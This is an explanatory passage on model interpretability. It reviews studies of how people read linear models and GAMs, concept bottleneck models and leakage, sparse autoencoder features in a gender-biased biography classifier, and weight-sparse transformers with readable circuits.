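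The results for the invented apartment cannot show whose estimates were more accurate, because it had no true price. The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. It was the only apartment for which the two models predicted different prices, with the two-input model predicting $1.2 million and the eight-input model $1.1 million. People without a model came closer to the true price than people with one. Among those with a model, the people who saw its coefficients made larger errors.

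However, for this apartment the distance from the model's price did not differ significantly between the groups. This is probably because the measure counts any distance from the model's price as a correction, even in the wrong direction. If the model's price of $1.2 million is already too high, someone who answers $1.3 million counts as making a $100,000 correction, though their answer is even further from the true price. The team took direction into account in the fourth experiment.

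### Guessing first and flagging odd cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was information overload, with the numbers on the screen drawing attention away from the apartment itself. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When people made their final estimates, the screen still showed their guesses of the model's price. Those who had seen two coefficients could work out that the model's price would be high, so the guess in front of them was high.

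In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. The team measured how far they moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's price} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees the model's price of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million gives the model a weight of 0.5. People again did not give significantly more weight to the visible two-input model than to the hidden eight-input one. This time, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's prices for the unusual apartments about as well as those who did not.

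Having to name a price first may have made people look carefully at the bathrooms. The evidence is indirect, because no group in the third experiment saw the model before naming a price. The comparison has to be with earlier experiments, which also differed in having longer training and asking people to guess the model's price.

A small pilot for this experiment suggests another benefit of estimating first. Participants saw the model after each apartment and then priced the next one. Those with the visible two-input model soon made first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it. They had probably learned the model's figure of $350,000 per bathroom and begun to use it themselves. This helps as long as the figure is right, but someone who has adopted a model's rule will find it hard to notice where the rule fails.

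The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the suspected anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's price. Everyone used the two-input model. For two invented apartments, half the participants saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. The table gives average estimates in millions of dollars.

| | 726 square feet, three bathrooms | 350 square feet, three bathrooms |
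|---|---|---|
| Model's price | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Coefficients visible, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Coefficients hidden, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Coefficients visible, message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Coefficients hidden, message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients took about $70,000 off each price, while the others took off about $180,000. With the message, both groups took off more than $200,000, and the remaining difference between them on the smaller apartment was not statistically significant.

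Visible coefficients still did harm after the team removed the guess, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole cause. The message removed the harm, which fits the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms. But it also fits the idea that people noticed the bathrooms and trusted the price anyway because they could see a calculation behind it. In either case, the message would have prompted them to think again. The team did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

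"Overload" also seems a strong word for two coefficients and a constant. If the amount of information were the problem, people shown eight coefficients should have done much worse on the unusual apartments than people shown two, but the team saw no strong effect of the number of inputs there. Distraction or misplaced trust describes the result at least as well.

### The coefficient that the researchers questioned

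The participants were laypeople who judged one apartment at a time. Nobody showed them the coefficients and asked whether $350,000 was a sensible price for a bathroom, or what other variables the model should include.

The researchers themselves found the fault by asking the first of these questions. They explain that the coefficients made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They add that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the bathroom coefficient therefore helped the researchers examine the model, although it hindered the people using it.

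Someone who read the two-input formula might also reasonably object that it leaves out bedrooms, but adding them hardly helps. The eight-input model includes bedrooms and five other facts, and before rounding it prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1,476,000 instead of $1,516,000. A linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. To fix the error, the builder would need an interaction term for bathrooms and bedrooms, and enough sales of such unusual apartments to fit it.

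Readers can also object to a coefficient that is sound. The eight-input model has a negative coefficient for total rooms, which overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants took the minus sign for a mistake and trusted the model less than they should have. Readers need to interpret the related coefficients together, as with the overlapping heart-rate terms in a hospital model.

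### Data scientists who trusted the graphs

*Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 paper by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, came closer to the task of checking a model. One of them was Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia GAM, so the study was not by opponents of such models.

Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six read the graphs of a GAM, and the other five had a black box and SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The researchers had built in six problems of kinds that other data scientists had described to them, and they asked a question designed to bring out each one.

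| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Age is set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Education appears as two inputs with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary ranges, such as 30 to 60 a week | 3 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 |

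Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem, yet participants found fewer than three problems each on average. Most noticed the first two, which take little study of the graphs. The four problems with particular inputs gave the 11 participants 44 chances to notice something, and they did so 11 times.

The altered ages produced a spike in predicted income at exactly 38. Badly filled gaps in the data created this false effect, whereas in QRISK they had erased a real one. Even someone without training in economics could doubt that income jumps at 38 and falls again at 39. Yet one participant who read the GAM's graph wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong, but the test used the same altered ages as the model and so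 was certain to show the same spike. On average, the participants rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Those who saw the GAM read values off the graphs more accurately and with less mental effort than those who saw SHAP. That counts in favour of transparent models, but fewer than 2% of respondents could accurately explain what the score axis of an effect graph, or of the SHAP equivalent, measures, and almost half did not understand it at all.

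For about half of the people surveyed, the team had rearranged the input names so that the least important ones appeared at the top of the ranking. These people had less confidence in the model, especially if it was the GAM, so they had noticed something. But few wrote down a specific suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across the survey, roughly two thirds considered it ready.

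Some participants made up reasons for what they saw, as the doctors in Münster had tended to do. One wrote that the model was right to favour widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited assets. Inheriting assets does not raise a person's earnings, but the explanation sounds plausible enough that it can stop people from questioning the model further.

People with more machine learning experience, and people who read the graphs more accurately, were less willing to put the model to use. But one participant with only two months of experience worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, because those people would soon be older. Someone can raise this objection without much experience by treating the graph as a claim about real people.

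The study tested experts in building models, not specialists in wages or employment. They also knew that approving a bad model would have no consequences for anyone. Doctors or economists might do better on their own subject, though expertise doesn't guarantee it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites a study in which users of medical decision software relied too heavily on its recommendations over their own expertise.

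### Ways to make faults easier to notice

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists, who work with machine learning at 20 companies in fields such as banking and health care. They report that people with different roles often check a model together, comparing their expectations with one another's as well as with the model. Joint checking would have suited the census model, because one person may be bothered by a spike that another explains away. But the interviews only recorded what practitioners say they do, and did not measure how many faults joint checking catches.

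The evidence is strongest for pointing out unusual cases, because the team randomly chose who saw the message, and it improved people's estimates whether or not they saw the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could detect such cases automatically. That would work for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but it would not have helped with the pneumonia model, because asthmatics with pneumonia are not unusual patients and the error affected all of them.

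They also suggest asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's. Someone reviewing a GAM could likewise sketch the curve she expects before looking at the effect graph. A spike at 38 would then contradict her sketch, which should make the spike harder to explain away, though neither team tested this.

A third suggestion, also untested, is to hide a model's coefficients until the user asks for them. This makes sense for someone who prices apartments all day, if somebody else has already examined the coefficients. If nobody has, hiding them removes the easiest way to discover that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom.

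The wording of a question may also matter. When Kaur and colleagues asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, ten of the 11 data scientists saw the problem. When they asked about the relationship between age and income, only four noticed a problem, although the spike was in the graph in front of them. This second question invited a description instead of naming a possible fault, as the first had. A reviewer could therefore ask what besides a real effect might have produced the oddest feature of each graph. The reviewer could also check the list of inputs for missing information that an expert would want about a case.

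## Neural networks: finding the variables inside the model

People could ask whether $350,000 was a sensible price for a bathroom because the apartment model had an input called bathrooms. A neural network that grades knee X-rays instead takes the brightness of each pixel as an input, which gives 262,144 inputs for an image 512 pixels wide and 512 high. Radiologists have no opinion on how the grade should change when one of these values rises. The same pixel may show bone in one patient and the gap between two bones in the next. If the technician moves the knee by a centimetre, most of the values change but the diagnosis stays the same.

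Text is only a little easier. Every word means something, but its effect depends on the words around it. "Nursing" in a biography suggests a job if the person is nursing patients, but not if she is nursing a grudge. A graph of the word's average effect would mix the two cases.

QRISK's readers could see from its list of inputs that waist measurement was missing. An X-ray image contains every visible sign of disease and much that is irrelevant, so readers need to know which of these things a neural network uses. The network forms its own variables from the image in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called neurons, and each neuron combines numbers from earlier layers using weights set during training. A doctor who could see all the weights would still have little to check, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things.

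### Grading knees through ten named findings

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with this by splitting the network in two. The first part, $g$, estimates ten clinical findings from the image $x$. The second part, $f$, calculates the grade from those ten numbers and nothing else:

$$\text{grade} = f(g(x))$$

The ten findings are bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places in the knee, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Radiologists already use such findings to assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of osteoarthritis severity. Radiologists had recorded these findings in the data, which covered 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. The trained model needs only the image.

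The team compared three ways of training the two parts. They could train each part separately on the recorded findings, train the second part on the first part's estimates, or train both together. Joint training minimises

$$\text{error in the grade} + \lambda \times \text{error in the findings}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ holds the ten numbers closer to what radiologists recorded. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error on a grade from 0 to 3. It also gives results for a second task, identifying 200 species of bird through 112 attributes such as wing colour.

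| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Two parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Second part trained on the first part's estimates | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

Using the named findings did not reduce accuracy on knees, but using the attributes did reduce it on birds. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists largely define the grade by these findings. For some other questions, such as whether a patient's pain will get worse, there is no agreed list of findings.

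The bird attributes did make the model less dependent on scenery. In another test, the team trained the models on images with each species pasted onto its own kind of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Even 48% is a high error rate, so the backgrounds still interfered with recognising the attributes.

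A radiologist can question the list of findings much as doctors questioned QRISK's inputs. She would notice that it leaves out cysts, worn bone and calcium deposits in the cartilage. The records contained eight findings of these kinds, but Koh and colleagues dropped them because at least 95% of the training X-rays showed none, and including them made the grades less accurate. The paper's main text still includes calcification among the ten findings, and only the appendix shows that the team had removed it.

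### Correcting a finding

A doctor can also overrule the model on a single finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second part computes the grade as $0.2 + 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spurs}$, and that the first part rates both findings at 2. The grade is then 2.2. If the doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, she can set the spurs rating to 0, and the grade falls to 1.4. The real second part is a small neural network, so its effects are not simple coefficients, but she can still change a finding and see how the grade changes.

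The team tested this idea without doctors, simulating their corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the recorded findings. Correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The model may perform worse in a clinic than this result suggests because of how the records were made. Radiologists had looked for bone spurs and hardened bone only in people whose original grade reached 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, entered zeros for everyone else. A recorded spur therefore means that the patient's grade reached 2 at some point, while a zero may mean only that nobody looked. Using these values could give the model part of the answer, which a doctor with a new X-ray would not have.

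Corrections also depend on the second part using the number labelled "bone spur" as a measure of bone spurs. When the team set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so that training put little weight on the findings, replacing the estimates with the recorded values made the grades slightly less accurate.

### How a missing finding gets back in

The likely reason is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond that concept. Suppose the first part of a model outputs the probability of a bone spur, and the second part multiplies the log odds of that probability by 0.5. Cysts raise the true grade but are not on the list of concepts. Training can then lead the first part to output 90% for a knee with only a spur and 99% for a knee with a spur and a cyst.

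| Knee | Reported probability of a spur | Log odds | Added to the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, no cyst | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Spur and cyst | 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Both reports are correct because both knees have a spur, but the cyst added 1.2 to the grade. If a doctor confirmed the spur in the first knee by setting its value to 99%, she would raise the grade as if she had found a cyst.

Leakage changes the input values themselves, whereas ordinary omitted-variable bias distorts a coefficient but leaves the inputs as measured. With leakage, a reader can agree with every finding on the list and still not know what produced the grade.

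*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using named features of the tumour. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the named features. If the model stores signs of spread in its score for how aggressive the tumour looks, a doctor who corrects that score also changes the model's information about spread.

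They measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's score and its true value reveal about the outcome. If $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the model's score and $y$ the outcome, then

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $I$ is how much knowing the first quantity reduces it. Suppose half of all knees are severe. A true finding that matches severity 80% of the time removes 28% of the uncertainty. If the model's score for that finding matches severity 95% of the time, it removes 71%, and the leakage is 0.44.

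A model can have this problem and still be accurate. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, and both got every concept and every final answer right. When the team replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%.

They also removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which is consistent with the models storing the missing information in the remaining scores. Models with a linear final part also usually leaked more when the outcome depended nonlinearly on the concepts. A builder who chooses a linear final part for its readable coefficients may therefore get less meaningful inputs.

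The surest remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass on only yes or no for each concept, so the second part cannot use the difference between 90% and 99%. This lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. With the reduced lists, a second part that used the true concepts could identify only 84% of birds and 84% of skin lesions, compared with almost 100% before.

This drop suggests a way to check for missing variables without relying on a reader to notice them. Before building the model, the developer can try to predict the outcome from the recorded concepts alone. If even a flexible method predicts poorly, the list of concepts probably lacks something, though the result does not show what. Parisini and colleagues recommend this check as the first step in designing such a model.

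A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck model, about 0.10 for two more elaborate designs, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the outcome from the image without using its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also found that the stability of their own leakage measure varied with the classifier they used to estimate it.

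### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to treating all leakage as a fault. A model cannot recognise reptiles reliably if "scales" is missing from its concepts. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can think of every useful concept beforehand, so a strict bottleneck would be too inaccurate to use. He proposes training models to also predict well when a person has set every concept to its true value, which would keep corrections useful even if some information leaks.

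This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions that respond sensibly to corrections, but it helps less with finding out which variables a model uses. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But a strict model without "cysts" will make wrong predictions for some patients with cysts, and a doctor who looks at those errors may work out what is missing. A leaky model may predict correctly for the same patients, which would give the doctor no reason to look for a missing variable.

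Even in the strict model, the first part, which turns pixels into findings, is still a black box. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same knee X-rays and bird photographs, showed that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it.

### A biography classifier that learned gender

A bottleneck model needs people to name the variables and label the training data with them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead looked for variables in a network after training. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but deliberately used only biographies of male professors and female nurses. A rule based on profession and a rule based on gender would both be right every time, so more test data of the same kind could not show which one the classifier had learned.

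The classifier was a linear score on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The team tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. In a regression with gender as an input, a reader could have seen this from the gender coefficient, but here the inputs were words and the classifier's coefficients applied to neurons.

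To find something readable, the team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate neurons into more meaningful units called features. The method has five steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the list of neuron values at one point in the network.
2. Train a second network to turn each list into a much longer list of feature strengths. Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every number in the original list.
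3. Have it rebuild the original list by multiplying each feature's strength by a fixed pattern and adding up the results.
4. During training, penalise both the error in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given word.
5. Look at the passages where a feature is strongest, and give it a name.

In symbols, the autoencoder splits a list of neuron values $x$ into

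$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its pattern, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the values from the first two patterns with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7, or from the third pattern alone with a strength of 5. The penalty on strength favours the third pattern because the total is lower. If that pattern is strong mainly in passages about women, a person might label it "female", although neither neuron has that meaning by itself.

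### Removing 55 of 67 features

The team then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers, and found 67 that mattered. For each one, they looked at the passages where it was strongest and the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. Accuracy on the balanced set changed as follows:

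| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ideal accuracy for gender is 50%, which is what guessing would give. The last column shows the accuracy for whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, the classifier classified least accurately.

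The edit is similar to deleting the asthma term from the pneumonia model, except that later layers also use the features, so removing them can disrupt the rest of the calculation. Retraining repaired most of that damage. The retraining used the original misleading biographies, so the classifier could have learned gender again in another way, but its gender accuracy fell slightly further. Removing the features seems to have left little about gender for it to relearn.

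The neurons were much less useful. The team could recognise a meaning in essentially none of them, so they had a program choose 55 neurons using the balanced data. Even with that advantage, the result was worse than with the features people chose. When the program chose 55 features the same way, it matched the people on profession accuracy, at 88.5%, but its accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

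This is one of the clearest cases in which people used domain knowledge to correct a neural network. They already knew that gender should not decide a person's profession, and did not need biographies of male nurses to show it. But the people who judged the features had also designed the problem they were looking for, and gender is easy to recognise in text. An unfamiliar variable, such as a change in how a hospital measured clotting, might produce features that no reviewer could identify.

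### Labels and the part that stays unexplained

People label a feature by guessing its meaning from examples. A feature that responds most strongly to passages about women may also respond, less strongly, to something else that the strongest examples don't show, such as family life. Anyone who removed it as a gender feature would also remove that other information. In a GAM, by contrast, whoever recorded the data named the inputs, and a reader can look up what they mean.

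The remainder, $\varepsilon$, has no label. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the neuron values. In a separate test on grammar, removing the remainder from the network's main channel severely disrupted the model. A variable that the autoencoder missed could therefore affect the result through the remainder, and no one would find it by inspecting the features.

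Better autoencoders can shrink the unexplained remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography test with specialised autoencoders designed to catch rare concepts. Before retraining, accuracy on profession rose from 88.5% to 90.2%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. The additional features explained some of what the earlier ones had missed.

People can also read only a limited number of the model's internal units. To explain how the model makes a verb agree with its subject across a clause, as in "the athlete that the managers like does", Marks and colleagues limited themselves to 86 units so that they could label them all. Those units reproduced only 21% of the model's performance on the task. Larger sets reproduced most of it but took longer to read, the same difficulty the doctors in Münster had with 85 graphs.

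It is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found a network's own variables, because those variables are usually unknown. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose variables were known. In each layer, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at once, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of eight known patterns. They trained an autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. It rebuilt the layer's output with under 4% error, but the patterns it found were often wrong. The average similarity between a true pattern and the closest one found was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. A variant that predicts a layer's output from its input reached 0.71.

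An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's numbers well with the wrong variables, just as QRISK predicted well with the wrong coefficient for cholesterol. The test covered only one layer of one small model, and it does not invalidate the biography result, where removing the features had the intended effect. But it is a reason to test a feature by changing it before trusting its label.

### Networks in which most weights are zero

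In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In an ordinary language model, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next step of the calculation. The researchers trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

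The models were tested on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and the points where they read or write values) and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the team froze everything else in the network at its average value, but it mostly failed when they disabled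 only the circuit.

A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It has seven nodes and four connections, and its signal is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{length of the text so far}}$$

If the signal exceeds a threshold, the model writes two closing brackets. A programmer will object that the number of closing brackets a list needs doesn't depend on its length. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 units of text give a signal of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 50 units, they give a signal of 0.04, so it closes only one.

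Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed it in the full model by making the lists longer. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment.

The check was easy here because Python has fixed rules about brackets. The team studied only three of the 20 circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly interpret the calculation in the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

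### Cost and later work

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers also connected a sparse model to an ordinary one, translating between them at each layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons in code had a weaker effect. If this worked more generally, people could read the sparse model and use it to check an ordinary one, but these are two small demonstrations.

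Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. For each weight they sampled, a language model wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech". A rule passed if switching the weight on only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, and switching it on everywhere else restored at most 25%. They then repeated the test on new text. Two of the models, one sparse and one ordinary, came from a 2026 project by Drori, who trained them on simple stories.

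| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, only about 15% of the nonzero weights have a short rule that passes. Among the weights with the largest effects, roughly a quarter do. The first column also shows that labels can be unreliable if nobody has tested them on new text. In Pythia-70M, 12% of the weights seemed to have a meaning, but almost none of those meanings held up when tested.

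Korznikov and colleagues limit how many neurons are active without restricting the weights, which may take less computation. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error. Their model was trained on short children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and reversing it makes "eat" much less likely. But with all 11 switched off, "eat" keeps a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the network also contribute. Across 15 other examples, the typical circuit had 12 neurons.

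A model that completes children's stories or closes brackets is far less capable than the models people use for medical or legal questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it is still a challenge to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that sparse training takes much more compute than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They do not expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.
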